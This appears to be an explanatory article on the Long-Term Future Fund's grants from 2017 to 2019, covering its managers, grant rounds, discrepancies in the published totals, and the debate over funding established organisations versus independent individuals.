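# Long-Term Future Fund grants to independent alignment researchers, 2017 to 2019

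## The fund and its managers, 2017 to 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund collected donations, mostly from people in the effective altruism movement, and granted them to work meant to protect humanity's long-term future. It opened in February 2017 on EA Funds, a donation platform run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). It kept making grants well past 2019, until its managers decided to close it. For the first year and a half, one man chose the grants. He made five, all to organisations. In late 2018 a team of five replaced him and began making grants to individuals, including some for AI alignment research outside any university, company or institute.

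Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to try to work out where a donation or a career would do the most good, and who then give or work accordingly. Its main causes are global health, farm animal welfare and reducing existential risks, which are events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The main argument for working on existential risk is that if the future could hold far more people than are alive today, even a small cut in the chance of losing it is worth a great deal. Many who accept that argument regard advanced AI as the largest such risk.

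Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is difficult because engineers usually train a system on a stand-in for what they want, such as a score or a set of examples, and a capable system can do well on the stand-in in ways that nobody wanted. Some alignment researchers run experiments on existing systems. Others do conceptual research, which tries to define the problem or build its theory before there are experiments to run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley was a centre of conceptual work in these years, and much of the discussion took place on the websites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Conceptual researchers need money for living expenses more than for equipment, so a grant of $30,000 can cover a good part of a year's work.

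### How the money moved

A pooled donor fund spares its donors most of the work of choosing charities. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the new funds to mutual funds and divided the donor's problem into four questions: which problem areas matter most, which interventions would make progress on them, which charities carry out those interventions best, and which of those charities have a funding gap that nobody else is likely to fill. Donors answered the first question by picking a fund and left the other three to its manager, who would know the charities and, just as important, what other funders were planning.

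Donors who gave through the platform transferred ownership of their money to CEA, which set it aside for the fund they had chosen. The manager could only recommend grants, and CEA's trustees had to approve them before CEA paid the recipients. Vaughan compared the arrangement to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose holder advises on grants without owning the money. By 2019 CEA was checking that each recommended grant fitted its charitable objectives and was practicable to pay, a process the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) described as due diligence.

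The managers' choice of grants was never quite final. Vaughan warned donors that the structure required trust in CEA, which would have to use discretion if a manager resigned with money still in the fund or recommended a grant at odds with the fund's description.

### One manager, five grants

CEA announced the plan on 8 February 2017. CEA's *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017) proposed four funds. Elie Hassenfeld would manage the one for global health and development, Lewis Bollard the one for animal welfare, and Nick Beckstead the two for the long-run future and movement-building. All three worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, or Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that had grown out of GiveWell. The platform opened later that month as a three-month trial.

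Beckstead was a program officer at Open Philanthropy. He had also spent several years advising a large private donor through the EA Giving Group, an early funder of the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Vaughan cited that record as a reason for confidence and disclosed that Beckstead was a CEA trustee and that CEA had received a good deal of the Giving Group's money.

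Vaughan gave two arguments for letting people who already directed a foundation's money manage small donors' money as well. The first was practical. Nobody knew how much the funds would raise, and Open Philanthropy's staff would be studying these areas anyway, so little effort would be wasted if the sums were small. The second concerned the worst case, in which the manager found nothing better than the charities Open Philanthropy already supported. He could then give the fund's money to one of them, and Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount, so the donor would in effect have added to the foundation's budget. The donation would do at least as much good as the last dollar Open Philanthropy spent. That is a reasonable minimum for a donor who trusts Open Philanthropy, but it doesn't explain why a separate fund is needed. Vaughan's answer was that a manager could use it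 for projects too small, too urgent or too unusual for the foundation. Vaughan also conceded that the arrangement put more money under the control of a few people and might narrow the range of views behind it. CEA aimed for Open Philanthropy staff to make up no more than half of the managers in time.

The first grant fitted the idea that the fund would support small, early projects. In March 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a new non-profit that gave administrative and technical help to researchers on existential risk, asked for $50,000. The fund held $14,838, and Beckstead granted all of it. The rest of the $50,000 came from the EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund, according to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017).

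Beckstead, whose full-time job was making much larger grants at Open Philanthropy, recommended nothing more from the fund for over a year. That single grant was still its whole output in the spring of 2018, while donations kept coming in. Then, in July, Beckstead (2018), in *July 2018*, paid out everything in the two funds he managed. Four of the grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund:

- $488,994 to MIRI;
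- $174,021 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making;
- $162,537 to CEA, for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities;
- $91,450 to 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

He set the amounts roughly by the number of staff at each organisation, but gave MIRI somewhat more because donors had shown more interest in the Long-Term Future Fund than in its sister fund. He thought these organisations were much less short of money than before, so he suggested that they spend the money on saving their employees' time, for instance with better electronics or help with childcare, but didn't require this. He gave nothing to university researchers because he expected university rules to make such spending difficult. That September, MIRI (2018) thanked him for the grant, calling him the fund's "departing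 administrator".

### A team of five

CEA announced Beckstead's successors in the autumn of 2018. The chair was Matt Fallshaw, a co-founder of Bellroy who had helped build and host the original LessWrong and EA Forum websites. The other members were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy; Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong and had earlier worked at CEA; Matt Wage, who joined the sister fund's team at the same time; and Alex Zhu, who had co-founded a business software company. Beckstead stayed on as an adviser, alongside Jonas Vollmer of the EA Foundation. The managers were volunteers who also had other work.

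Several of the managers had close ties to the organisations and people that would apply. Fallshaw had joined MIRI's board in 2014, had only recently left it, and still spent nearly half his time on MIRI projects, as he told a commenter under the announcement. MIRI received $40,000 and then $50,000 from the first two rounds he chaired. He also said that he had picked the team partly for its connections to advisers and likely grantees. CEA presented such connections as an advantage, saying that a group would have wider personal networks than one person and would therefore hear of more projects. It also expected a group to put more hours into finding and vetting grants, have more capacity to publish its reasons, and give more people practice at grantmaking. In reply to a commenter who thought others had foreseen the old system's problems long before, CEA acknowledged that feedback from donors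 and the community had largely inspired the change.

The new arrangement was a pilot. The funds with teams were to make grants three times a year, in November, February and June, whereas Beckstead had followed no public timetable. The global development fund kept Hassenfeld as its only manager and was to serve as "something of a control group". CEA thought teams were most likely to fail through deadlock or bad group dynamics, and it let each team design its own decision method. The Long-Term Future Fund's team was considering approval voting, in which voters mark every option they find acceptable and the options with the most marks win. For the April 2019 round, the managers used a mixture of independent voting and discussion towards consensus, according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019).

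The team's first round, in November 2018, was a hurried one, because the managers wanted to finish before the season in which most donors give. They granted $95,500 of the roughly $120,000 they had:

- $21,000 to Jan Kulveit for the second year of a summer school on AI safety;
- $20,000 to Ozzie Gooen for an online community of forecasters;
- about $4,500 to Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco for an informal meeting on AI safety on the last day of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference;
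- $40,000 to MIRI;
- $10,000 to Ought, a non-profit that tried to put alignment ideas to work in practical applications.

Individuals were now among the recipients, but for events and infrastructure. Nobody yet received money to do alignment research on his or her own.

More than 50 smaller projects had applied despite the short notice, and the managers would have been interested in giving them about $250,000 in all. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) uses these applications to estimate how much money the fund could use. If similar applications arrived every three months, smaller projects could absorb about $800,000 a year. If those projects received 40 per cent of the money and established organisations 60 per cent, the fund could use about $2 million a year in total. At the time, it had about $25,000 left.

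### The rounds of 2019

Early in 2019, when applications for the next round had been open for about a month, the fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, and the managers reopened applications for another two weeks. The donation equaled more than three-quarters of the total they later recommended in that round. Without it, the fund could not have paid for a round close to that size.

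In April the managers recommended $923,150 for 23 recipients. CEA paid $875,150 to 21 of them. Private donors funded the other two grants, of $20,000 and $28,000, after CEA had rejected one and before it had decided on the other. Three of CEA's 21 payments were general support for organisations: $150,000 to CFAR and $50,000 each to MIRI and Ought. These three made up 29 per cent of what CEA paid, well below the 60 per cent assumed in the November estimate. The other 18 payments went to named people for purposes ranging from a biosecurity meeting to online videos about alignment, and four of them were for technical alignment research.

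Fallshaw left the team that summer, and Wage became chair. CEA announced both changes on 9 July in *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

The total to use for the August round is $415,697, the figure in EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), because it matches the sum of the thirteen grants listed there. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave a total of $439,197 for the same thirteen grantees, but the amounts in that post add up to $409,197, which is $30,000 less. The two lists differ on one grant. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, who was writing fiction about existential risk, has $20,000 on the fund's own page and $13,500 in the forum post. The $30,000 discrepancy within the post looks like a single grant that somebody removed from the list but not from the total. The managers mentioned an unnamed applicant who had accepted money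 from another source, which would fit, but they gave no amount.

The managers had also recommended $150,000 for CFAR in August, but the fund never paid it. Without it, the round contained no general grant to the established organisations that had received most of the fund's money a year before.

The November 2019 figures have a smaller discrepancy, which can be resolved. Habryka (2019), in *Long-Term Future Fund*, announced $471,000 for fifteen grants. His list originally gave $23,000 for a second grant to Dixon-Luinenburg and $52,000 for the Topos Institute, which was organising a meeting of mathematicians, and with those amounts it adds up to $471,000. A reader noticed that the explanation further down gave only $20,000 for Dixon-Luinenburg, and the list was corrected. On the fund's own page, where Habryka (2019) gives the same reasons for the grants, the Topos grant is $50,000 and the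 headline total is $466,000, although the old total of $471,000 still appears beneath the list.

| Round | Decided by | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Beckstead | 1 | $14,838 |
| July 2018 | Beckstead | 4 | $917,002 |
| November 2018 | Team | 5 | $95,500 |
| April 2019, recommended | Team | 23 | $923,150 |
| April 2019, paid | Team | 21 | $875,150 |
| August 2019 | Team | 13 | $415,697 (forum post: $439,197) |
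| November 2019 | Team | 15 | $466,000 (announced as $471,000) |

### How much money this was

The three rounds of 2019 total about $1.76 million with either figure for November, not far below the $2 million that the managers had guessed they could use. Over the whole period the fund paid out about $2.8 million, a third of it in Beckstead's five grants. Most of the team's 54 grants were far smaller, and the median grant in each 2019 round was $30,000.

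Only a small part of this paid for individuals' technical alignment research. Four people received a total of $120,000 for it in April, two received $50,000 in August and four received $113,000 in November. These ten people received $283,000, or 16 per cent of the year's total. This count includes two doctoral students but excludes forecasting, AI strategy and policy. It also excludes three grants, worth $43,000 together, to people who wanted time to study before starting on AI safety research; including them raises the share to 19 per cent. Most of the rest went to training camps, forecasting projects, policy work, biosecurity, community spaces, coaching, fiction, a note-taking program and support for CFAR, MIRI and Ought. A donor's complaint about the fund in 2019 could therefore easily be about something other than alignment research.

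The Long-Term Future Fund was tiny compared with Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* puts Open Philanthropy's recommended grants for 2019 at over $200 million across all causes. In April 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a two-year grant of $2,652,500 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2019)*, 2019), one and a half times what the fund paid out that year. In May, Open Philanthropy committed about $2,325,000 over five years to eight doctoral students in machine learning through its AI fellowship, or about $58,000 per student per year (Open Philanthropy, 2019).

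Habryka thought small grants suited the fund's position among these funders. He told a commenter under the November announcement that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, concentrated on larger grants to organisations, so the remaining opportunities tended to be small and early-stage. He thought a growing project should start with the fund's money and move to a larger funder once it had enough of a record for that funder to judge. Organisations of two to six employees might stay too small to be worth a large funder's attention, and he said the fund could support those for longer, though he had not yet found many he was keen on. The commenter was not persuaded that the larger funders were funding the rest adequately, and said that around half of the roughly seven effective altruist organisations they knew well, with between 3 and 40 people each, were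 frustrated with the funding they could get.

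## The case for funding organisations the grantmaker already knew

Beckstead had taken nearly the opposite view of the fund's role a year and a half before Habryka. In April 2018, while he still ran the fund alone, he told donors that he was not reviewing unsolicited proposals for small new projects, meaning one or two people working for a year or two. He expected to give the money mostly to organisations he knew and had supported before. In July, the EA Forum post *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018) quoted his update and urged people to stop donating until CEA or Beckstead came up with a better plan for the money.

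### Too little time, and the risk of harm

Beckstead's first reason was that he lacked the time to vet such projects properly. Checking two strangers and their plan takes hours even if they want only $30,000, and at Open Philanthropy he could spend those hours on grants many times larger. CEA's *Effective Altruism Grants project update* (2017) reports that its small-grants programme had given out about £600 per hour of staff time, and estimates that Open Philanthropy gave out about £20,000, more than thirty times as much. CEA warned against reading much into the ratio.

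Beckstead said he worried less about wasting money than about the harm a poorly vetted project could do. He thought it could represent an important idea badly, or fail but stay around too long, keeping a better project from taking its place. He also mentioned other kinds of harm without listing them. If wasted money were the only risk, a busy manager could still fund a few small projects after a quick look and accept that some would fail.

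A bad grant can do harm beyond the money lost. Suppose a fund pays two people $40,000 to teach newcomers about risks from AI, and they teach it badly. The donors lose $40,000. Some of the newcomers may also dismiss the subject for years, and someone who would have taught it well may see that a course already exists and do something else.

Beckstead also thought grants to existing organisations had good expected returns, so if he ignored an unknown project, he gave up only the difference in value between it and those grants. Funding it without knowing more might leave the field worse off than making no grant. He would still consider an unsolicited proposal if someone he trusted strongly recommended it, and he might fund a new initiative that he had found valuable but that didn't suit Open Philanthropy.

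He gave no example of a project that had done this kind of harm, so it is hard to say how much weight the worry deserves. A commenter on the July post thought it was hubris to believe that a small new organisation would do net harm by representing the movement badly or by not disappearing fast enough. The commenter also thought it very unlikely that organisations with little need for money would use extra funding better than a new one would.

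Although the argument is a good reason not to fund projects without vetting them, it doesn't justify leaving the fund with someone who has no time to vet. The commenter suggested paying other people to do the work. Beckstead agreed in July that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find a qualified one.

### Where small projects were supposed to go

Beckstead thought other funders could do what he couldn't. In April he told people with small projects to apply to EA Grants, the CEA programme behind the £600 figure, and in July he added the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the fund's first grant. He called this a sensible division of labour. He expected that, as the two programmes matured, most perceived funding gaps would come from disagreement with the grantmakers' taste rather than a shortage of money. CEA's *CEA update, July 2018* (2018)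 also names him as the investigator of an Open Philanthropy grant that would partly support EA Grants.

EA Grants funded individuals and small organisations in any of the movement's cause areas. In the programme's first public round, in the summer of 2017, CEA received 722 applications, chose 22 to fund and passed another 11 to Open Philanthropy. CEA planned a budget of about £2 million for 2018, with year-round applications.

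That didn't happen. When Beckstead sent people to EA Grants in April, it was closed to the general public. *CEA update, April 2018* (2018) explained that CEA had been too ambitious about how many projects one team could handle. CEA was taking applications by referral, though readers of the update could put themselves forward through a short form. It planned to reopen the programme fully by the end of June. According to *CEA update, August 2018* (2018), the programme was still referral-only and the new target was the end of October. CEA reopened it on 17 September for four weeks and let at most 100 applicants past the first stage.

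The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's new programme offered grants to individuals for projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects, from a budget of $750,000. A full-time grantee could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary, and an anonymous committee of at least three people would rank the projects. This was close to what an independent researcher needed, but applications closed on 30 June and Beckstead recommended the programme on 23 July. On that day, a stranger with a good project could not apply publicly to either this programme or EA Grants. Beckstead acknowledged this about EA Grants and hoped for a public round soon.

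Some small projects still got funding. *EA Grants applications are now open* (2018) reports that CEA had agreed to 22 grants worth about $850,000 through referrals, almost as much as Beckstead paid out from the Long-Term Future Fund that summer. CEA admitted that relying on referrals made it less likely to find people outside its networks, and thought that some people might never have developed a good project because they didn't know the money was there.

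The programme's later history counts against Beckstead's plan. In *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program*, Ross (2019) reported that staff with other jobs had run EA Grants part-time until she took over in December 2018. They had kept poor records and had sometimes promised grants verbally without fully documenting them, and at least one grantee had waited about a year for payment. In her first eleven months Ross made 11 grants, worth about $150,000 in total, and she thought the programme would probably not continue in its existing form. Beckstead couldn't have known all of this in April 2018, but the missed public round was already a warning.

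### What the delay cost

People in the movement had been asking about the funds' inactivity since at least September 2017, when Ben West raised it in a Facebook group. In late January 2018 Henry Stanley, who had donated through the platform, listed each fund's unspent balance in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018). The Long-Term Future Fund had $348,167 unspent, which a commenter calculated was 95 per cent of everything it had received. The animal welfare fund, whose manager was also an Open Philanthropy program officer, had 18 per cent unspent. When Stanley asked CEA about the balances, it said that managers had a great deal of discretion over timing and tended to pay out large sums infrequently.

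Stanley returned to the subject in April. He objected that there was no schedule, so donors couldn't tell whether it would be better to give directly to a charity. He also argued that the longer a fund held a donation, the further its plans might drift from what the donor had wanted. He proposed payments every three months or so. If a manager was too busy, the money could go automatically to the leading charities in the area until the manager had time to choose again. Beckstead planned to make grants about once a year, and each time either to spend most of the money or to explain why he was holding it.

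Stanley argued that delay reduced the value of donations, citing a late 2017 survey in which effective altruist organisations put their average discount rate on donations at 12 per cent a year. At that rate, if a fund holds $1 million for a year, the money is worth about $120,000 less to the organisations that eventually receive it. Stanley also complained that CEA kept the balances in cash, but the 1 or 2 per cent they might have earned in government bonds was a much smaller loss.

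By July the critics were using a balance of over $1 million, which was too high. CEA's *EA Funds* update that summer explained that the balances published in March had included donations people had reported but CEA had not received, and that some large ones came from people who were only testing the website. Beckstead paid out $917,002 in mid-August. Even if the fund had held all of that since Stanley's first count in late January, the loss over six and a half months would be about $60,000. Holding $348,167 for the ten months before the count would add about $35,000. The true loss was probably well below the $95,000 total, because donations came in throughout the period.

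The 12 per cent rate is doubtful. Stanley found it surprisingly high for organisations with access to so much of Open Philanthropy's money. Beckstead's view in July that his grantees were much less short of money than before also suggests that a delay did them little harm. But if waiting a few months hardly mattered to them, it is less clear that they were the best place to send the money. When a two-person project never starts because it has no funding, its whole value could be lost.

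CEA defended the delay by arguing that a good grant made later is likely to beat a rushed one, at least for a while. At 12 per cent a year, a grant made a year later has to do about 14 per cent more good per dollar to make up for the wait, which a manager who spent the year looking for better projects could well achieve. Beckstead instead said he had concentrated on his Open Philanthropy grants because more money was available there, and that the fund became a larger priority only after an influx of cryptocurrency donations. The delay had not visibly improved the choice of grants, and the July post complained that they went to exactly the organisations donors would have guessed.

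### What donors had been led to expect

The July post also concluded that Beckstead had not done what CEA told donors to expect. On the fund's page, under reasons not to donate, CEA had warned people who preferred established organisations that the manager had a record of funding newer ones and that "this trend is likely to continue" if promising opportunities existed. The post compared this warning with the April update.

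Beckstead replied on 2 August that the page as a whole gave the opposite impression. Its main description said that the fund would support organisations working to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it referred donors to a list of groups he had funded before, such as the Future of Life Institute and CFAR. He thought the natural reading was that donors were giving him money to regrant at his discretion. The warning was there because he might fund many new organisations and wanted donors to know the risk. He conceded that "likely" was too strong and that "may" would have been better, and he regretted the wording.

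He was right that the page never promised a fund for newcomers. The critics' reading was still reasonable, especially since Vaughan had justified a separate fund in 2017 by pointing to projects too small or unusual for Open Philanthropy. Beckstead said that how much would go to new organisations had been an open question at the start. Since then, EA Grants had started, he had met fewer new organisations he wanted to prioritise than he expected, and Open Philanthropy's support for established ones had grown faster than he expected. He acknowledged that the last of these changes was a reason to favour newcomers, but thought the other two outweighed it. The post's author accepted that he had acted in good faith and blamed CEA for not telling donors that the plan had changed.

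A different commenter thought the fund was redundant. Beckstead had investigated Open Philanthropy grants of $2.7 million to CEA and $3.75 million to MIRI since the funds opened, so he controlled two pots of money for the same causes, and donors were adding to the smaller one. By Beckstead's account in CEA's summer update, the donations did add something. He chose the July recipients in large part because he had wanted to make his Open Philanthropy grants in these areas larger and had not been able to. But CEA gave up its early belief that the managed funds would significantly improve the average donation. It now thought that donors closely involved in the movement might do better on their own, particularly if they knew of an early project that needed money.

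### Whether good projects were going unfunded

Beckstead's case is strong if few good small projects lacked money, or if nobody had the time to find them. His impression that there were few is weak evidence, because he was not reading unsolicited proposals. CEA had looked at hundreds of applications in 2017. It estimated that about a quarter of the projects it funded would not have happened without the grant, and that the others would have received less of the grantees' time. This suggests that good small projects did lack money, though the estimate came from the people who had chosen the projects. The smaller projects that interested the new team in its hurried November round also suggest this.

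Ross, who was less sure, told a commenter in late 2019 that she didn't know how much of a shortage there was, and that small projects probably lacked support and feedback more than money. The commenter strongly suspected that CEA's unmet promises had contributed to a shortage, because potential donors overestimated how much money was available to early projects.

The lack of time was easier to establish. Beckstead had none to spare, and EA Grants had too few staff to take open applications. While that lasted, giving to organisations he already understood was a defensible use of the money. But CEA could look for people with more time. According to its summer update, Beckstead had told it in April that he was interested in stepping down, and by late May it had begun looking for successors who could make grants at least twice a year.

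## The case for backing individuals on the managers' own judgement

The managers who replaced Beckstead considered the kind of application he had turned away. Most of their published reasons come from Habryka, who wrote more than half of the explanations in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 announcement and answered most of the questions below it, though he reminded readers that he had only one of five votes. The general case for backing individuals is largely his, because the other managers wrote more briefly and kept to the merits of particular grants.

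### What the large funders left

Habryka's evidence that the large funders left good small projects short of money came from the applications his fund received. When a fundraiser asked how much more money the fund could use, he replied that every round brought many applications about as good as the weakest ones the managers funded. He thought further grants would be at most 20 per cent less valuable than those. That figure was a guess about applications his own fund had rejected, but unlike Beckstead, he had read them.

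Eli Tyre did the kind of work that a large funder would find hard to pay for. He had helped alignment researchers through difficult conversations, organised workshops and done small research projects, including one on birth order among mathematicians. Many of these jobs were too small for anyone to have arranged a way to pay him, so he had done a lot of work without proper pay. The managers recommended $30,000, partly so that he could hire contractors. This was a community grant, like many of the grants Habryka's general arguments covered.

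Ozzie Gooen, the commenter who questioned Habryka about larger funders in November, had received $90,000 for his forecasting projects from the fund's first two rounds under the new team. In a comment on the fund's November post, he said he was generally more comfortable giving an organisation money to hire someone than funding one person to work alone, because a group that specialises in one kind of project can judge applicants better, mentor them and lend them its reputation. He also pointed out that the other three EA Funds gave mostly to medium-sized organisations. He accepted that individuals might be neglected enough to be the better choice, but only up to some amount. He suggested that the fund might move to larger grants once it had $4 million a year, more than twice what it gave in 2019.

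Habryka replied that few medium-sized organisations applied, and that most of those that did were not competitive with the individuals. He named one exception, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that he said the managers would probably have funded two rounds earlier if another donor hadn't stepped in. After a private conversation, the two men agreed more about the value of such organisations.

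One of the April grants paid a person directly instead of funding someone else to hire him. John Salvatier, a researcher with a grant from CEA's EA Grants programme, asked for money to hire Connor Flexman. Habryka talked to Flexman and decided to recommend $20,000 for him directly, because he wanted Flexman to work with Salvatier but be free to change projects if he turned out not to contribute much. The direct grant gave Flexman that freedom, but it also meant that nobody would have an employer's responsibility for supervising him.

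An outside donor, Larks (2019), also wanted the fund to favour small projects. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, part of a yearly survey of AI safety organisations for donors, argued that many donors can judge large organisations for themselves, because these organisations ask the public for money and donors can look at their work. Donors give to the fund to support small projects that they could not find or fund on their own. Passing part of a donation to a large organisation that the donor would not have chosen is in effect a small tax on the donor. But the tax could be considerable, since in April 2019 the managers recommended 27 per cent of the money for CFAR, MIRI and Ought.

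Habryka found Larks's argument "reasonably compelling" but said it was not his main reason. Gooen answered that Larks was an unusually well-informed donor. Other donors might not have time to compare organisations, or might trust a dedicated team more than themselves, and a second fund for medium-sized groups could serve them. The argument is about what donors want from the fund, so it could be right even if a large organisation would do more good with the money.

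### Large successes and the value of trying people out

Habryka expected the impact of causes, people and projects to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few account for much of the total good done. He thought the distribution was probably log-normal, which means that the logarithm of impact follows a bell curve and the best projects can be hundreds of times better than the typical one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a project one standard deviation above the middle of the curve does 7.4 times as much good as the middle one. The best 2.3 per cent of projects would then produce half of all the good. A fund that picked 20 projects at random would have only a 37 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

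Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants may fail because a few large successes could make up for them. If impact is distributed this way, the typical grant is a poor measure of the fund. But it is also hard to tell whether the managers have good judgement, because good and bad funds would both have long runs of failures.

Heavy tails are not in themselves a reason to fund individuals. Habryka raised the subject when he was discussing MIRI, as a reason to give more to an organisation he already thought excellent. An organisation's staff, philosophy and choice of problem change slowly, so if these make it unusually good now, much of the next donation should be well spent too. He then gave three considerations on the other side:

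- he had a lot of trouble telling which projects were in the tail;
- when funders are that uncertain, they may learn more by spreading money over many projects;
- too much money can make an organisation hire too fast or lose focus, and can harm the field around it.

He remained confused about how much more money would help MIRI, and recommended $50,000.

If a few grantees produce most of the value, small grants can help the managers find them. Beckstead's $488,994 for MIRI in 2018 would have paid for sixteen grants of $30,000. The managers could have seen what each person did with the money, then given more to the best. This only works if someone checks the results. Habryka told a commenter that systematic follow-up would take too much of the managers' time, and that for the moment he would evaluate old grants when the same people applied again, as he expected many to do. But a grantee who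 failed and never reapplied could go unnoticed, so the managers would learn less from failures than from successes.

### People between jobs

Habryka recommended a $30,000 grant to Tegan McCaslin, who was looking for work as a researcher after recently leaving AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He gave two reasons that apply to many independent researchers.

One was that people need what he called runway, enough money to live on for some months while they find the right work. Organisations working on existential risk had been short of money for years and had paid low salaries, so their employees had few savings. When a job didn't work out, they had to look for income at once, which left little time to consider what had gone wrong, learn new skills or try out several organisations. He thought higher salaries would be a better solution, but he didn't expect them soon.

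His other reason was that it is easier to move a skilled and trusted person to a new role than to find someone new. He said Y Combinator, a startup investor, gives companies roughly the same advice. McCaslin already understood the community and had proved trustworthy, which would take an equally able outsider a few years.

He had read only a little of McCaslin's work and said her research was not why he recommended the grant. He would want to read much more of it if she asked for more money to work alone. When the fund gave her another $40,000 in November, he cited drafts she had sent and recommendations from researchers she had since worked with.

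The runway argument is a good reason to support people between jobs, but not necessarily with grants of $30,000. A commenter pointed to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which gave free board and lodging to people working on effective altruist projects and spent about $7,500 per person per year. McCaslin's grant would have kept four people there for a year. Not everyone can move to Blackpool, and those who can may still need other income or colleagues nearby. The hotel had applied unsuccessfully in the same round. Habryka had concerns about its management and culture, but by the time he published his feedback he favoured covering its costs for the next year.

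The commenter also argued that if people knew the community would support them between jobs, they could donate some of the savings they were keeping for such periods. A shared fund would need less in total than everyone's separate savings, because many people would never have to draw on it. The commenter acknowledged that, as with other insurance, some people would take less care to avoid needing it. Another commenter thought that this, together with free-riding, was a big problem.

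The argument for funding people the managers already trust is weaker as a general policy. Doing so costs less this year, but an outsider has to earn that trust only once and can then move between roles as cheaply as anyone else. If every funder saved money by choosing insiders, nobody would pay for an outsider's first years. The managers relied heavily on referrals, but they did not apply the argument everywhere, since they also funded a few people to begin studying AI safety.

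### Judgements that are hard to explain

A critic of the April round thought that grants needed either evidence that outsiders could see or strong reasoning in its place. Habryka thought grantmakers should instead fund whatever they believed would do the most good, without restricting themselves to evidence they could easily pass on to others. Afterwards they should put a lot of effort into explaining what they could, and look for counterarguments and evidence that might change their minds.

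A manager who has worked with someone for years may know a good deal about that person's reasoning that won't fit into a few paragraphs. A manager who ignores this knowledge because readers can't check it will pass over projects he has good reason to think are better. Habryka said he could have given arguments for some of the April grants that were easier to defend in public. He instead gave the reasons that had persuaded him, and apologised that some would be hard to follow.

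One fund manager didn't always trust his own view, and for one alignment grant he relied on researchers who were more enthusiastic than he was. But judgement that outsiders cannot examine may also reflect bias or friendship, and the manager may not be able to tell. Donors would have to rely on the managers' record, and in April 2019 this team had completed only one round, in a hurry.

Habryka guessed that most donors would want the managers to make risky grants, but he wasn't sure. The fund's page listed reasons not to donate, and the first was that the managers looked for early opportunities, which might have neither proven methods nor a strong record. He offered to suggest clearer wording to his colleagues.

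### How the managers chose in April 2019

The managers had about a month to consider almost 100 applications. They listed the applications in a spreadsheet with a column for each manager and for the two advisers, Beckstead and Vollmer. Each person could score an application from −5 to +5. They scored mostly independently and abstained when they had a conflict of interest.

The managers then held several video calls and tried to discuss every application that at least one person thought was a good idea. They agreed on whom to interview and which referees to contact, and on the next call they discussed what they had learned. Habryka also talked separately with other managers about deeper disagreements, such as whether certain approaches could work at all and how much money should go to individuals.

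People changed their scores considerably after these conversations. By the end, almost every grant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3. An application could reach that total with two supporters even if nobody else wanted it, since five scores of +3, +3, 0, −1 and −1 add up to 4.

Some managers were still unhappy with the method, and Habryka came to think it encouraged too much consensus. Many of the highest-scoring applications seemed vaguely good to everybody but excited nobody. If most of the value comes from a few exceptional projects, these could be the wrong applications to fund.

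In the second half of the month, the managers tried another method. Each proposed two lists of grants, one for 15 per cent of the budget and one for another 45 per cent. Grants on the 15 per cent list went through mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The managers then added grants from the 45 per cent lists until the money ran out.

If the budget was close to the $923,150 the managers eventually recommended, each manager's 15 per cent was about $138,000, enough for four grants of $30,000 but slightly too little for CFAR's $150,000. If all five managers used their 15 per cent in full, on different grants, they would decide three-quarters of the budget between them. That would leave a quarter for the proposals on their 45 per cent lists, which together could be worth more than twice the whole budget. Habryka did not explain in what order the managers took grants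 from those lists.

To see how the two methods can differ, suppose a fund has $200,000 and five managers, so each manager's 15 per cent is $30,000. Two applicants want $30,000 each, and the fund can pay only one.

| Invented application | Scores from the five managers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 |
| B | +5, +1, 0, 0, −1 | 1 |

If the managers go by the average score, they fund A. If each manager has a personal allocation, the one who gave B a +5 spends the $30,000 on B. The manager who gave B a −1 has doubts but doesn't think it harmful enough to veto. A is nobody's favourite, so nobody spends a personal allocation on it, and the 45 per cent lists have no money left for it.

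B may well be the better choice if impact is heavy-tailed, because a scale that stops at +5 can't show how much better a project might be. Suppose a score of +2 means 10 units of good and +5 means 100. A is worth 10 units on average. B is worth 20, even if its one supporter has a one in five chance of being right and the project otherwise achieves nothing. But with nearly 100 applications and five managers, some of the strongest enthusiasm will be mistaken. The veto protects the fund against projects that look harmful, but it does less to stop useless ones.

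In April, the two methods gave almost the same result. The managers adopted the new one, which added one grant and dropped another. This suggests that Habryka's worry about consensus mattered little in that round. But the managers had already spent weeks discussing the applications and revising their scores, so they may have agreed on most applications by the time they switched methods. Personal allocation could make more difference to a team that had talked less. The Long-Term Future Fund still used scores for other purposes, such as counting the high-quality applications in its report on the November 2020 round, which it did by the average score managers gave each one.

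Habryka also wanted more than one team to consider the same applications, because any single team would miss good ones. He thought a team needed at least three people to notice possible harms, and that a team of six or more would probably do better as two independent teams. In April, the managers recommended $50,000 for a community centre in Moscow after the EA Meta Fund, which supported movement-building, had rejected it. Second opinions like this can get good projects funded after a rejection, but they can do the same for harmful ones. Habryka accepted the idea only if the teams told each other about risks.

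### The $10,000 minimum

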